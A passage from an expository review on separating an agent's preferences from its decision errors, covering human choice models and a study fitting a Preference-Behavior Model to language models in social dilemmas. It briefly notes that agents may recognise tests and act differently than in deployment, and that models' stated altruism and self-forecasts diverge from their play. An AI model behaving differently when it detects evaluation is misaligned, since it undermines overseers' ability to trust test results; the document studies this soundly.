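Some assumption about the goal or the planner therefore has to come from outside the data. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a few would be enough for observation to do the rest. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, had already shown how this could work. They assumed that an agent makes softmax errors and may also have false beliefs or a bias towards the present. The bias takes a form that psychologists call hyperbolic discounting:

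weight on a reward at delay d = 1 / (1 + k × d)

With k = 1 and delays in days, an agent prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. As with the supplier's rebate, its preference reverses as the payments get closer. A naive agent does not foresee this, so on its way to a vegetarian café it walks past a doughnut shop and goes in. A sophisticated agent expects that it would give in, so it takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

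Evans and colleagues considered many possible agents, each with its own utilities, beliefs, discounting and level of noise, and compared them using Bayes' rule:

P(agent | choices) ∝ P(choices | agent) × P(agent)

In one test, an agent ate at the doughnut shop on two of three trips and took the long route to the café on the other. The method gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A model without the bias inferred that the agent preferred the doughnut shop, and had to treat the café trip as noise.

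Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54 per cent thought the agent preferred the café, which is too close to an even split to be strong support. Even close agreement would not refute Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that people can judge one another's goals only because they share assumptions that did not come from observation. The method needs such assumptions too. Its softmax rule never favours worse actions over better ones, which rules out the agent that seeks losses and chooses badly, even though that agent would fit the data equally well.

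An agent's errors can help an observer infer its preferences, if the observer knows what kind of error the agent makes. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent moves away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so an observer cannot tell from its move which reward it wants. An over-optimistic agent risks the hole and heads for the larger reward, and so shows which one it wants.

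#### Three favourites from four choices

Assumptions about errors still leave a great deal open if the observer has few choices to work with. Akgün and Gerasimou (2026), in *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, give an example that works equally well with suppliers. A buyer picks X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, and picks X when all three are available. No single ranking can account for this, but several kinds of limited rationality can:

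| Explanation | Favourite |
|---|---|
| Ranks X above Y above Z, but overlooks X when the only alternative is Z | X |
| Ranks Y above Z above X, but considers only X when X and Y are both available | Y |
| Rejects Z whenever Y is available, then ranks what remains as Z above X above Y | Z |

The buyer has a different favourite under each explanation. The first two explanations come from different models of limited attention, and the third comes from a model of shortlisting. Including these three, the four choices fit 11 explanations under the first model, 6 under the second and 12 under the third.

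Akgün and Gerasimou narrow these explanations down by preferring ones closer to rational choice, such as those in which the buyer overlooks fewer options. They applied this criterion to experiments in which people chose from menus of up to four or five options. Most people's choices fitted a single ranking. For the others, the criterion often excluded thousands of explanations when there were four options and hundreds of thousands when there were five. Favouring rationality is itself a normative assumption, and it will mislead the observer if the agent is less rational than they suppose.

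### One low contribution, three explanations

The same ambiguity arises in games where an action affects another player and later rounds. Suppose a player and a partner each receive 10 tokens in each of two rounds. Whoever contributes all 10 gets 5 back, and the other gets 8. The partner contributes nothing in round 1, and in round 2 it contributes half as much as the player did in round 1.

A player that puts three quarters of the weight on its own payoff and one quarter on its partner's should contribute in round 1. The immediate effect is worth 0.75 × (−5) + 0.25 × 8 = −1.75. The partner's response in round 2 raises the player's payoff by 4 and lowers the partner's by 2.5, which is worth 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 2.5 = 2.375. The total is about +0.6.

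Now suppose the player keeps its tokens. It may be selfish, in which case contributing is worth −5 + 4 = −1. It may care about its partner but look only at the current round, in which case contributing is worth −1.75. Or it may care about its partner and look ahead but count the next round at half its value, which gives −1.75 + 1.19 = −0.56. The table shows the value of contributing under each explanation in this situation and two others.

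| Situation | Selfish, looks ahead | Cares, looks at one round | Cares, halves the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner later contributes half as much | −1.0 (keeps) | −1.75 (keeps) | −0.56 (keeps) |
| Partner later contributes the same amount | +3.0 (contributes) | −1.75 (keeps) | +0.63 (contributes) |
| Last round, and contributor gets back 9 of its 10 | −1.0 (keeps) | +1.25 (contributes) | +1.25 (contributes) |

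The three explanations predict the same choice only in the first row. We can identify the player that looks at a single round when its partner matches the full amount, and the selfish player when contributing in the last round costs little.

### The Preference-Behavior Model

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts apply this logic to language models. Their Preference-Behavior Model has one set of parameters for what an agent values and another for how its choices depart from the best ones. They estimate both from the same games.

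#### What the agent values

The agent's utility depends on its own total earnings X, its partner's total earnings Y and an environmental outcome E:

U = [m × ((1 − s) × X + s × Y) − q × |X − Y| + g × E] / 10

The material weight m sets how much earnings matter, and s is the share of that weight that goes to the partner's earnings. The inequality weight q is positive if the agent dislikes a gap between the two players and negative if it likes one, and g is the environmental weight. The weights satisfy m + |q| + g = 1, which fixes the scale of utility so that it can be separated from precision. Dividing by 10, the number of tokens a player receives each round, sets the unit.

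Only the ratios between the weights affect choices. For example, an agent with s = 0, m = 0.25 and g = 0.5 would give up two of its own tokens for one unit of environmental benefit, if neither choice changed the gap in earnings.

Because g cannot be negative, the model cannot represent an agent that wants to damage the environment, and would have to attribute such an agent's choices to other motives or to errors. It can represent hostility towards the partner only indirectly, through the inequality term.

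#### How the agent departs from the best choice

The full calculation gives each action a value that includes later rounds:

Q(full) = expected change in utility this round + δ × value of the best continuation

The one-step calculation leaves out the second term. Five parameters describe the agent's behaviour:

| Parameter | Meaning | What the prior favours |
|---|---|---|
| β | Precision of softmax choice | High precision: about a two-thirds chance that β exceeds 20 |
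| δ | Weight on the next round relative to this one | Little discounting: average 0.8 |
| ω | Chance of considering only the current round | Full planning: average 0.2 |
| b | Tendency to repeat the last action, or to avoid it if negative | No tendency: centred on 0 |
| ε | Chance of a lapse | Few lapses: average 0.2 |

For each of the two calculations, the agent chooses an action a with probability

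P(a) ∝ exp(β × Q(a) + b × r(a))

where r(a) is 1 if a was its previous action and 0 otherwise. The combined choice rule mixes the results and adds lapses, with n as the number of actions:

P(a) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P(a | full) + ω × P(a | one-step)] + ε / n

A higher value of the parameter ω means less planning, the reverse of the mixture weight w. ω also has a narrower meaning, because the one-step component still weighs earnings, inequality and the environment, which makes it a short calculation rather than a heuristic in the strict sense. The repetition bias is closer to a strict heuristic.

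For example, take the player from the first row of the previous table that cares about its partner, looks ahead and does not discount. Suppose it must either contribute all its tokens or keep them. On the model's scale, contributing is worth 0.0625 in the full calculation and −0.175 in the one-step calculation. With β = 20, the player contributes with probability 0.78 when it plans fully and 0.03 when it doesn't. If ω = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the overall probability is

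0.9 × (0.8 × 0.78 + 0.2 × 0.03) + 0.05 = 0.61

The full calculation assumes that the agent will make the best choice in every later round, so the agent in this model does not foresee its own lapses or habits, just as the naive agent on its way to the café does not foresee giving in to temptation.

#### Fitting both parts together

Abels and colleagues gave every combination of material, inequality and environmental weights the same prior density. Their priors for the behavioural parameters favour optimal play, as the table shows, so the fit attributes choices to errors only when the data support doing so. Akgün and Gerasimou choose between explanations on similar grounds. The drawback is that the fit will tend to infer an unusual preference when the data cannot distinguish one from a consistent mistake.

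The researchers then used Bayes' rule, as Evans and colleagues did. A set of parameters becomes more plausible when it gives high probability to the actions the agent took. This produces a range of plausible parameters, and uncertainty about the agent's errors carries over into the estimates of its preferences.

Suppose the three explanations for the low contribution each have a prior probability of one third, with β = 20 and no lapses. When the player keeps its tokens in the first situation, the probability that it is selfish rises only to 34 per cent. If it then contributes in the second, the probability of selfishness rises to 59 per cent and short planning is nearly ruled out. If it also keeps its tokens in the third, the probability of selfishness reaches 94 per cent. Twenty more refusals in the first situation would have been less informative about selfishness than one choice in each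 of the other two situations.

Some parameter settings predict the same choices, so no amount of choice data can distinguish them. An agent that gives later rounds no weight (δ = 0) makes the same choices as one that always looks at a single round (ω = 1). An agent with zero precision and no repetition bias behaves like one that always lapses. Any preference for one of these explanations over the other would come from the priors.

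### Three social dilemmas and 24 personas

Abels and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 4 31B, Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B. Each model played against a scripted partner for one to five rounds. Both players received 10 tokens a round and chose a whole number from 0 to 10.

The public goods game was a two-player variant of the one described earlier. In the collective-risk dilemma, both players might lose part of what they had kept if their combined contributions fell below a threshold. In the common-pool resource dilemma, the players put effort into extracting a shared stock. The return per unit fell as total effort rose, and the stock could collapse permanently. The researchers reported environmental effects separately and never converted them into tokens. In some public goods games, contributions harmed the environment, so helping the partner meant harming the environment.

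Each of the three games had 500 generated scenarios with different payoffs, lengths, starting gaps and partners. Every model played 100 of the scenarios ten times and the other 400 once, under each of 24 personas and in a control condition without a persona. The personas were instructions about which outcomes to care about. One told the model to care only about its own material outcome, and another to balance other people's earnings with equality and the environment. Twenty-three personas had a numerical target for each weight. The other told the model to care about none of the outcomes, so it had no target.

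The models also completed 15 questionnaire-style tasks for measuring preferences, such as choosing how to split tokens with a passive recipient or how much to give to an environmental cause. Ten were established instruments, and Abels and colleagues designed the other five. All the tasks involved single decisions, so the fit for them used only precision and lapses.

#### Questionnaires suggested more altruism than the games

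Without a persona, all three models appeared to weight their own and the other person's payoff about equally in the questionnaire-style tasks. In the games, the inferred share of weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero. The weight on the environment was also high in the tasks and lower in the games, where it was near zero for all three models in the common-pool game and for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game. Inequality had little weight in either setting.

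Planning errors might have explained the difference, so the researchers looked separately at final rounds, which require no planning ahead. They used the parameters fitted to the questionnaire-style tasks to predict final-round choices. In every game, all three models earned more for themselves than these parameters predicted.

The altruistic answers may have been sincere and accurate despite the selfish play. The recipient in the tasks was passive, whereas the partner in the games received tokens and made decisions, and an agent might reasonably be less generous to someone who can earn. The environmental tasks mentioned a non-profit organisation with a stated cause, or the retirement of European emission permits, whereas the games used abstract units. Either difference could change an agent's choices without changing its underlying values. The questionnaire answers were still a poor substitute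 for observed play in predicting behaviour in games, just as the models' stated preferences failed to predict their effort in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment.

#### Inferred weights broadly followed instructions

The inferred weights correlated with the personas' targets at 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool game and 0.83 in the questionnaire-style tasks. Across the games, Gemma (0.92) and Qwen (0.91) followed their personas more closely than Muse (0.85).

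These correlations come largely from differences between widely separated targets. For inequality targets of −1 and 1, the average estimates in the games were −0.99 and 0.98. But the method hardly separated intermediate targets for the material weight, with average estimates of 0.47 for a target of one third and 0.48 for a target of one half. The correlation can be high despite this compression because it requires the estimates to rise in line with the targets, not to equal them.

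Part of the mismatch may come from the targets. One persona called for "particularly strong consideration" of environmental consequences, but its numerical target gave the environment and material payoffs equal weight. A model that favoured the environment would therefore have followed the persona's wording without matching its numerical target.

For the persona that cared only about the environment, the estimates varied widely between games. The target was 1, and the average estimate was 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.42 in the common-pool game. The models may have followed the instruction less closely in the common-pool game. But restraint in that game can protect both the stock and the player's own earnings, so the choices may also have been weaker evidence of which of the two the model was prioritising.

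#### Both preferences and errors helped prediction

To test the fitted model, Abels and colleagues predicted choices in held-out scenarios. They compared it with four simpler models:

| Simpler model | Preferences | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect obedience | As instructed | Almost none |
| Obedience with noise | As instructed | Softmax only |
| Obedience with all five behavioural parameters | As instructed | Fitted |
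| Optimal play for fitted preferences | Fitted | Almost none |

The full model predicted better than all four other models on the main measures, including how often the agent took the action the model gave the highest probability. The third model allows the same errors as the full model, so the full model's better predictions are evidence that the agents' preferences departed from their instructions. The full model also outperformed the fourth, which is evidence that preferences alone do not explain the choices.

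Neither comparison shows how much the mixture of full and one-step planning contributes. The fourth model has β = 10,000, so it gives almost no probability to even slightly inferior actions, and much of the full model's advantage may come from allowing some noise. A version with fitted preferences and softmax errors, but no other departures from optimal play, would have been a stricter test. The paper does not report results from removing the one-step component, discounting, repetition or lapses one at a time. It also does not report the fitted values of ω, so it is unclear how often the language models considered only the current round.

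#### Transfer between games

An estimated preference is of little use if it holds only in the game used to estimate it. Abels and colleagues therefore took both sets of parameters from one game and used them unchanged to predict play in the others. They compared these predictions with those of the perfectly obedient model, which uses the instructions but not the agent's past choices.

The transferred parameters usually predicted the agent's action at least as accurately as the obedient model did, and they always gave the observed choices higher probability. The second result means less, because the obedient model gives almost no probability to any action other than the one it predicts. The transferred parameters were somewhat less accurate for Qwen in transfers to the common-pool game, and for Muse in transfers from the common-pool game to the public goods game. For all three AI models, this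 last transfer was also less accurate at predicting what each player ended up with.

The collective-risk dilemma was the best source of parameters, perhaps because it combines an immediate personal cost, as in the public goods game, with the prevention of a collective loss, as in the common-pool game.

Successful transfer is good evidence that the method detects something stable. But the 23 personas differ so widely that the method could transfer to a new game by detecting only the broad tendency of each. Transfer within the control condition would show whether it can also detect finer differences that don't come from instructions.

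### Beliefs about the partner

The prompt described the partner's rule, such as always contributing 5 tokens or copying the player's previous contribution, so the agent never had to infer how its partner would behave. The researchers used the same rule to calculate the value of each action. This avoided one large source of ambiguity, because they note that with an unknown partner, a mistaken expectation could look like a preference.

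Distrust of the partner could also look like a planning error. In the second situation of the earlier table, the partner later contributes as much as the player did, and contributing is worth −1.75 now and 4.75 in the next round. If the player halves the value of the next round, the total is −1.75 + 0.5 × 4.75 = 0.63. The total is the same if the player does not discount but believes there is an even chance that the partner will match its contribution, and expects nothing otherwise. A player that puts the chance below 0.37 will keep its tokens, as will a player that looks at a single round. Choices from this situation therefore cannot show whether a player is impatient or distrustful.

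Disclosing the rule does not entirely remove the problem, because an agent may read the rule and fail to use it. An agent that never connects its own contribution with the partner's response will appear to look only one round ahead. Asking the agent what the partner would do after each possible contribution would show whether it understood the rule.

Abels and colleagues acknowledge that joint estimation does not uniquely separate preferences from decision-making. Their experiment also used only one description of each game and one wording of each persona. The model has no term for an agent's habit of favouring a particular number, such as 5 because it is in the middle, so fitting the model would attribute that agent's choices to some mixture of preferences, repetition and noise.

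### Experiments that narrow the ambiguity

#### Varied stakes

Changing the payoffs can separate preferences from one another, as the low contribution showed. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same amount can separate types of error, as it did for the supplier's contract. If the payoffs are ten times larger and β stays the same, the player that contributed with probability 0.61 reaches its limit, contributing with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.77. The limit is 0.95 in a game where both the full and the one-step calculation favour contributing. The lapse rate (0.1) can be calculated from the 0.95 limit and then used with the 0.77 limit to find ω (0.2).

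The experiment varied the returns to each player and the size of the environmental effects, but players always received 10 tokens a round. It therefore gave good information about trade-offs between outcomes and less about whether errors disappear when more is at stake.

#### Repeated choices

Repeating the same scenario shows how much of an agent's behaviour is noise. Suppose an agent contributes in 60 per cent of games overall. If it contributes in about six of ten repetitions of every scenario, its choices are noisy. If it always contributes in 60 per cent of the scenarios and never in the rest, its choices depend on the scenario, and a low β or a high lapse rate would be the wrong explanation.

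Repetition cannot show whether a consistent choice reflects a preference or a consistent mistake. Telling them apart requires a change in the scenario that matters under only one explanation. Evans and colleagues found that an agent's earlier choices in other situations helped human judges make this distinction. In one experiment, the judges had seen an agent go to the vegetarian café on two earlier trips and knew that it had accurate information about the restaurants. When it later went to the doughnut shop, they rated temptation as the most plausible explanation. In a second experiment, judges without this background more often suggested that the agent liked that shop or did not know about a closer one.

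#### Separately measured beliefs

The second group of judges had to guess what the agent knew. Removing that uncertainty can settle which of two explanations is right, even when they are opposites. If Alice knows that Bob has the weaker poker hand, calling shows that she wants the money and folding shows that she wants him to win.

With a language model, an experimenter can ask in a separate conversation what the partner will do next, decode a prediction from the model's activations, or tell the model what the partner will do. The first two methods may miss the belief the model acts on. Telling the model avoids the need to measure its belief, but works only as long as the model accepts and uses what it is told.

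The Preference-Behavior Model would be more useful in experiments that combine games where the partner's rule is disclosed with games where it is hidden. An experimenter could first estimate an agent's preferences and errors in games where the prompt states the rule, then have the same agent play the same scenarios without that information. If the agent's preferences and errors stay fixed, the experimenter can infer from the change in its choices what it expects from an unknown partner. The experimenter could check that estimate against the agent's own predictions of the partner's moves. If the two disagree, either the reported predictions do not guide the agent's choices, or hiding the rule has also changed how it plans.

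## How well mixed models predict

Separating an agent's preferences from its errors takes many observations and a careful experiment. For someone who only wants to know what the agent will do next, the effort is worthwhile if the fitted model predicts new choices better than a simpler method does. Whether it does depends partly on how we score the predictions.

### Accuracy, likelihood, calibration and completeness

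Suppose the purchasing agent receives 200 more offers of the contract worth +1, with the odds and stakes unchanged. It accepts 40 of the 100 offers that follow a failed delivery and 90 of the 100 that follow a successful one.

The table shows scores for several predictions of these choices. The calculator accepts at the same rate whether the last delivery succeeded or failed, because that result gives it no new information. The rate, estimated from earlier choices, is 0.64. The simple rule is to accept after a success and decline after a failure, with errors 1 per cent of the time. The mixture is the earlier one with w = 0.6.

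| Prediction | Accepts after failure | Accepts after success | Accuracy | Average log-likelihood | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | −0.693 | 0% |
| Calculator | 0.64 | 0.64 | 65% | −0.648 | 23% |
| Simple rule | 0.01 | 0.99 | 75% | −1.159 | Below 0% |
| Mixture | 0.44 | 0.84 | 75% | −0.508 | 95% |
| Agent's actual rates | 0.40 | 0.90 | 75% | −0.499 | 100% |

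Accuracy is how often the agent takes the action to which the model gives the highest probability. The simple rule and the mixture are equally accurate, although the rule gave its predicted action a probability close to 1 every time and was wrong in 50 of the 200 cases. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013) rejects accuracy as a measure because it depends only on which action a model ranks first.

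They use the likelihood instead, which is the probability that the model gave to the choices actually made. Analysts usually take its logarithm and average over choices. For the mixture, this gives

(40 ln 0.44 + 60 ln 0.56 + 90 ln 0.84 + 10 ln 0.16) / 200 = −0.508

Scores closer to zero are better. Each of the simple rule's 50 mistakes adds ln 0.01 = −4.6 to the total, so the rule scores worse than a coin toss.

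Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. The calculator is almost perfectly calibrated overall, since it predicted that the agent would accept 64 per cent of offers and the agent accepted 65 per cent. But it gives the same forecast for both kinds of offer, so good calibration alone does not make a model useful.

None of these scores shows how much room for improvement remains. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, proposed a measure that does:

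completeness = (error of a naive guess − error of the model) / (error of a naive guess − smallest achievable error)

If we measure error by negative log-likelihood and use a coin toss as the naive guess, the mixture's completeness is (0.693 − 0.508) / (0.693 − 0.499) = 95 per cent. The 0.499 is the error from predicting with the agent's actual rates, which is the lowest possible for a prediction based only on the last delivery.

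Fudenberg and colleagues applied the measure to 8,906 valuations by 179 students in Zurich, who stated the guaranteed amount they considered as good as each of 50 lotteries. Guessing a lottery's average payoff gave a mean squared error of 103.81, and prospect theory reduced this to 67.38. To find the smallest achievable error, the researchers used a lookup table that predicts the average valuation of each lottery in the training data. Its error was 65.58, so the completeness of prospect theory was

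(103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58) = 95%

Expected utility theory reached only 11 per cent. Most of prospect theory's remaining error arose because students valued the same lottery differently, so reducing that error would require information about the students rather than a better theory of lotteries.

A completeness score applies only to the situations tested. The cognitive hierarchy model was 67 to 68 per cent complete on two large sets of games, but 97 per cent complete on games where one action was much better than the others against a random opponent. A model of an AI agent could therefore score well because the experimenter chose easy cases.

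### Flexibility and restrictiveness

If w and the calculator's acceptance rate c are both free, the mixture can fit the purchasing agent's choices perfectly. It predicts acceptance with probability w × c after a failure and w × c + 1 − w after a success, so setting w = 0.5 and c = 0.8 gives the observed rates of 0.40 and 0.90. The mixture can match any two acceptance rates this way, provided the agent accepts at least as often after a success as after a failure. A perfect fit is therefore weak evidence that the agent combines a calculation with a rule.

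Held-out prediction does not solve this problem. With enough data, the fitted mixture will also predict new choices in the same two situations well, because it has simply learned the two rates. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, note that testing on held-out data tends to favour more flexible models as the data grow. They propose measuring flexibility separately, by fitting the model to many invented data sets:

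restrictiveness = average of (error of the best-fitting model / error of a naive guess)

A restrictiveness of 0 means that the model can fit anything the experimenter considers conceivable. A value near 1 means that the model does hardly better than the naive guess on most invented data. The experimenter chooses which basic assumptions the invented data must satisfy, such as that people prefer more money to less, and the restrictiveness depends on this choice.

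In the supplier example, suppose every pair of acceptance rates is equally likely and the error is the squared difference between predicted and actual rates. The calculator's restrictiveness is then 0.5. Adding the heuristic halves it to 0.25, because the mixture fits half of the invented pairs perfectly and the rest as well as the calculator does.

The table shows the results for two kinds of human choice: valuing lotteries over gains and choosing an action in an unfamiliar game.

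| Model | Completeness on real data | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Lotteries: expected utility | 18% | 0.81 |
| Lotteries: prospect theory, probability weighting only | 91% | 0.49 |
| Lotteries: prospect theory, three parameters | 95% | 0.29 |
| Games: cognitive hierarchy | 44% | 0.92 |
| Games: softmax response to a random opponent | 73% | 0.93 |
| Games: cognitive hierarchy with softmax errors | 73% | 0.82 |

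Three-parameter prospect theory was 71 per cent complete on invented data, which makes its 95 per cent on real data less impressive. The game models are less complete but more informative, because they fit real play far better than invented play. You could not see this difference in flexibility by counting parameters. The plain cognitive hierarchy and the softmax response each have one parameter and the combined model has two, but all three are much more restrictive than the two-parameter version of prospect theory.

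A model becomes more restrictive when the same parameters must fit more varied situations. Prospect theory's restrictiveness rose from 0.29 to 0.50 when the lotteries had three outcomes instead of two. An experimenter could multiply the purchasing agent's payoffs by ten and require the same w, belief and β to reproduce all four acceptance rates. The fixed-w mixture could then fit an agent that accepted almost every higher-stakes contract after a failed delivery only if w was close to 1.

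Ordinary completeness also scores a theory only at its best parameters, no matter how many poor predictions its other parameters allow. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) instead averages the error over all the parameter values the theory allows, weighted by their probability. Under this version, adding a heuristic lowers a model's score if most settings of the new parameter predict badly. The modeller has to choose the weights, but if a Bayesian model's priors were stated in advance, they are a natural choice.

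### The human record

#### Games

Wright and Leyton-Brown compared five models of human play on ten published data sets. They always tested each model on games that they had not used to fit it, which is harder than predicting more choices in the same games.

Nash equilibrium predicted poorly. In 82 per cent of the games, it gave zero probability to at least one action that somebody took, so the researchers added a chance of choosing at random. In the best fit, random choice accounted for well over half of the prediction.

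Models with softmax-like errors predicted better than models with limited strategic depth on some data sets and worse on others. A model that combined the two, quantal level-k, predicted best overall, though other models significantly outperformed it on four of the ten data sets. Oddly, its fitted parameters implied that more sophisticated players greatly underestimated how precisely less sophisticated players chose. Wright and Leyton-Brown suspected that the model was approximating a cognitive hierarchy, and they tested this directly.

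| Model | Parameters | Held-out log-likelihood above random play (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax errors, at most one step of reasoning | 2 | 87.4 |
| Quantal level-k | 5 | 108.7 |
| Quantal cognitive hierarchy | 2 | 110.5 |

The score of 110.5 means that the test data were about 10¹¹⁰ times as probable under quantal cognitive hierarchy as under random play. Each test set had about 1,386 choices, so the advantage per choice is only about 20 per cent, equivalent to raising the probability of the chosen action from 0.33 to 0.40 in a game with three actions. The one-step model's advantage is about 16 per cent, so most of the improvement over random play comes from a single noisy step of reasoning.

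The further steps added even less in Fudenberg, Gao and Liang's data, raising completeness from 72.7 to 72.9 per cent, which was not a statistically significant increase. Both studies support allowing for noise, but they used different collections of games, so the value of modelling strategic depth probably depends on the game.

Wright and Leyton-Brown later replaced random choice at the bottom of the hierarchy with simple heuristics, and every iterative model they tested predicted better. The gain was not specific to the one model they had used to select the heuristics. This is good evidence that people combine calculation with heuristics, at least the first time they play a game.

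#### Choices between gambles

*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) examines whether machine learning makes such theories unnecessary. It concludes that, with enough data, machine learning can predict human decisions better than psychological theories can, but that adding theory is likely to improve the predictions further.

In one of the studies behind this conclusion, a team led by Joshua Peterson collected choices on about 10,000 pairs of gambles. Neural networks with few built-in assumptions predicted well when trained on the full collection, while networks that followed the form of an economic theory needed less data. One of the best models was a mixture that combined different ways of valuing money and weighing probabilities, in proportions that depended on the gambles on offer.

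In 2025 Ori Plonsky and colleagues gave a machine-learning algorithm extra inputs drawn from a psychological model. The model assumes that people estimate expected values but also imagine a few possible outcomes, sometimes in a biased way. The combination predicted better than neural networks trained on large data sets, and it carried over well to new experiments. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) gives a reason to expect it to carry over, since economic models should predict less accurately than flexible algorithms on familiar data but be more portable to new settings.

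#### Centaur

A team led by Marcel Binz built Centaur in 2025 by fine-tuning a Llama language model on more than 10 million choices by 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of held-out participants better than specialised cognitive models in nearly every experiment, and it still predicted well after some changes to the tasks.

Critics object that Centaur predicts behaviour without explaining it, and they question what it has learned. When researchers removed the task instructions from its prompts, Centaur still often predicted better than the cognitive models, which suggests that it had learned patterns in people's sequences of responses. For example, if a participant keeps pressing the same button, the next press is easy to predict without information about what the button does. Such a pattern may be a real human heuristic, but a model that relies on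 it could fail on a new task where the pattern doesn't hold.

The human evidence thus favours theory most when data are scarce or the situation is new. A flexible algorithm may predict better when it is trained on millions of choices from the same kind of task.

### Applying human models to AI agents

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that human models will not transfer directly. He divides a human choice in a game into two parts:

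human choice = classical solution + systematic deviation

He attributes the deviation to people's limited ability to calculate. A language model that has read the solution to a well-known game can reproduce it without calculating, so its deviation should be close to zero. In an unfamiliar game, the model has to calculate and should make errors of its own. In models that reason before answering, these errors should depend on the computing budget and the length of the context.

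The paper reports no new experiments, and some of the evidence it cites counts against its claim. GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65 per cent of one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, compared with 37 per cent for people. The classical solution is never to cooperate, so the language model deviated more than people did in one of the best-known games. Newer models also departed from equilibrium in Foster's matching pennies experiment, although they could often work out what the equilibrium was. Teo allows a level-k or quantal response prediction to serve as the classical solution where Nash equilibrium is implausible, but this makes the claim harder to refute.

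His four proposed tests are more useful than the general claim:

| Test | What Teo expects of people | What he expects of language models |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the game, stakes and opponent | Deviations change, especially when the opponent is a specific individual | Deviations follow similarity to games in the training data |
| Examine the shape of the deviations | Skewed in the direction that a bias such as loss aversion predicts | No human-like skew |
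| Repeat the game | Choices depend on the player's own last choice | No such dependence |
| Reword the prompt at least five times | Deviations stay stable | Deviations vary |

Existing evidence counts against the third prediction, since the programs that Wang and colleagues fitted to Gemini and GPT OSS 120B included a tendency to repeat the last move. The fourth prediction fits better with the effects of labels, order and wording in earlier experiments. It also suggests that modellers should fit a model using some wordings and test it on others, because holding out some choices is not enough if every choice came from the same prompt.

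Parameters may also go out of date when a developer releases a new model. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 leading models from seven developers on 38 games and found that their behavioural profiles differed by developer. As the title indicates, the models were more alike in competitive play than in cooperation, so parameters estimated from one model are a riskier guide to another model's cooperation than to its competitive play. The set of games was designed so that others could repeat it on new releases and track such changes.

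### Running the agent again

The strongest alternative to any model of an AI agent is to run the agent itself repeatedly. Anyone with access to the agent can restore its starting state before each run, which is impossible with a person. If the purchasing agent accepts 40 of 100 identical offers, its acceptance rate is probably between 30 and 50 per cent. This estimate requires no knowledge of the agent's utilities, beliefs or heuristics.

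A measure from research on people can put the two methods on the same scale. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues describe a 2007 proposal by Erev and colleagues to express a model's accuracy as an equivalent number of observations. In the supplier example, suppose 0.40 and 0.90 are the agent's true acceptance rates. The mixture's average squared error is then

(0.04² + 0.06²) / 2 = 0.0026

Estimating each rate from n runs gives an average squared error of

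(0.40 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.10) / (2n) = 0.165 / n

The two are equal when n is about 63, so the mixture predicts about as well as 63 runs in each situation, while the calculator predicts only about as well as three. With two situations and an agent that answers in a second, most people would run the agent instead, though several circumstances could change that decision.

#### Many possible prompts

A set of runs covers only one situation, and a real offer may differ in price, delivery time, wording and many other respects. Ten features with three possible values each produce 59,049 combinations. Running each one 100 times would take nearly 6 million runs, or about $59,000 at one cent a run. Tasks with dozens of steps, such as managing a share portfolio, would cost far more. A model with a few parameters can be fitted to a sample of combinations and predict the agent's behaviour in the rest,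 if the agent responds to the features as the model assumes.

A flexible algorithm can also learn from such a sample, and it may predict better than the theory-based model if the sample is large, as it did with human choices. The modeller can generate much more data from an AI agent than from a person. The theory-based model is most useful when the new offers lie outside the range of the sample.

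#### Rare choices

If an agent takes a harmful action once in 10,000 decisions, there is a 90 per cent chance that 1,000 runs will include no cases. Finding none only shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below about 0.3 per cent. An agent making a million decisions could still take the harmful action up to 3,000 times.

A fitted model can estimate how often an agent makes rare choices, but the estimate depends heavily on the assumed pattern of errors. Softmax gives far lower rates for severe mistakes than the Cauchy cost does, and both may fit ordinary choices about equally well. A better use of the model is to predict how quickly a harmful action becomes more frequent as temptation increases. The modeller can then test that prediction by running the agent in situations that make the action more tempting, instead of extrapolating from cases where it never occurred.

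#### No access to the agent

The company that owns the purchasing agent can run it again, but a supplier negotiating with it usually can't. The supplier sees offers and replies, not the agent's instructions or memory. Even with access to the same underlying language model, the supplier would have to guess the rest of the prompt. The company may also be unable to rerun the agent if the developer withdraws the version it tested. In these cases, the agent's past choices may be the only evidence, and a model of its behaviour is a way to use them.

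Other players create a similar difficulty. Re-running a negotiation requires the other side to respond again, and a human supplier cannot be reset. The company could simulate the supplier, but it would then need a model of the supplier.

#### Tests that differ from deployment

A test run may not predict how an agent will behave in deployment if the agent recognises the test or if the stakes are hypothetical. For example, Gemini may have recognised the game in Foster's experiment from a particular paper, whereas an agent is unlikely to recognise a real contract that way.

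This objection applies equally to a mixed model fitted to test runs, because the model reproduces whatever is unusual about them. Both methods need checking against records of decisions made in deployment. Those records would also show whether a model estimated in tests assigns the right probabilities to real offers, which a good held-out score within the same test cannot show.

#### The agent's own forecast

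Asking the agent what it would do takes only one question, but its answer may be wrong. The models that Barkan and colleagues tested, for example, were overconfident about their own success. An agent may also describe what its instructions call for rather than what it would do. Its forecasts therefore need the same scoring as any other model's predictions.

### Comparisons still missing

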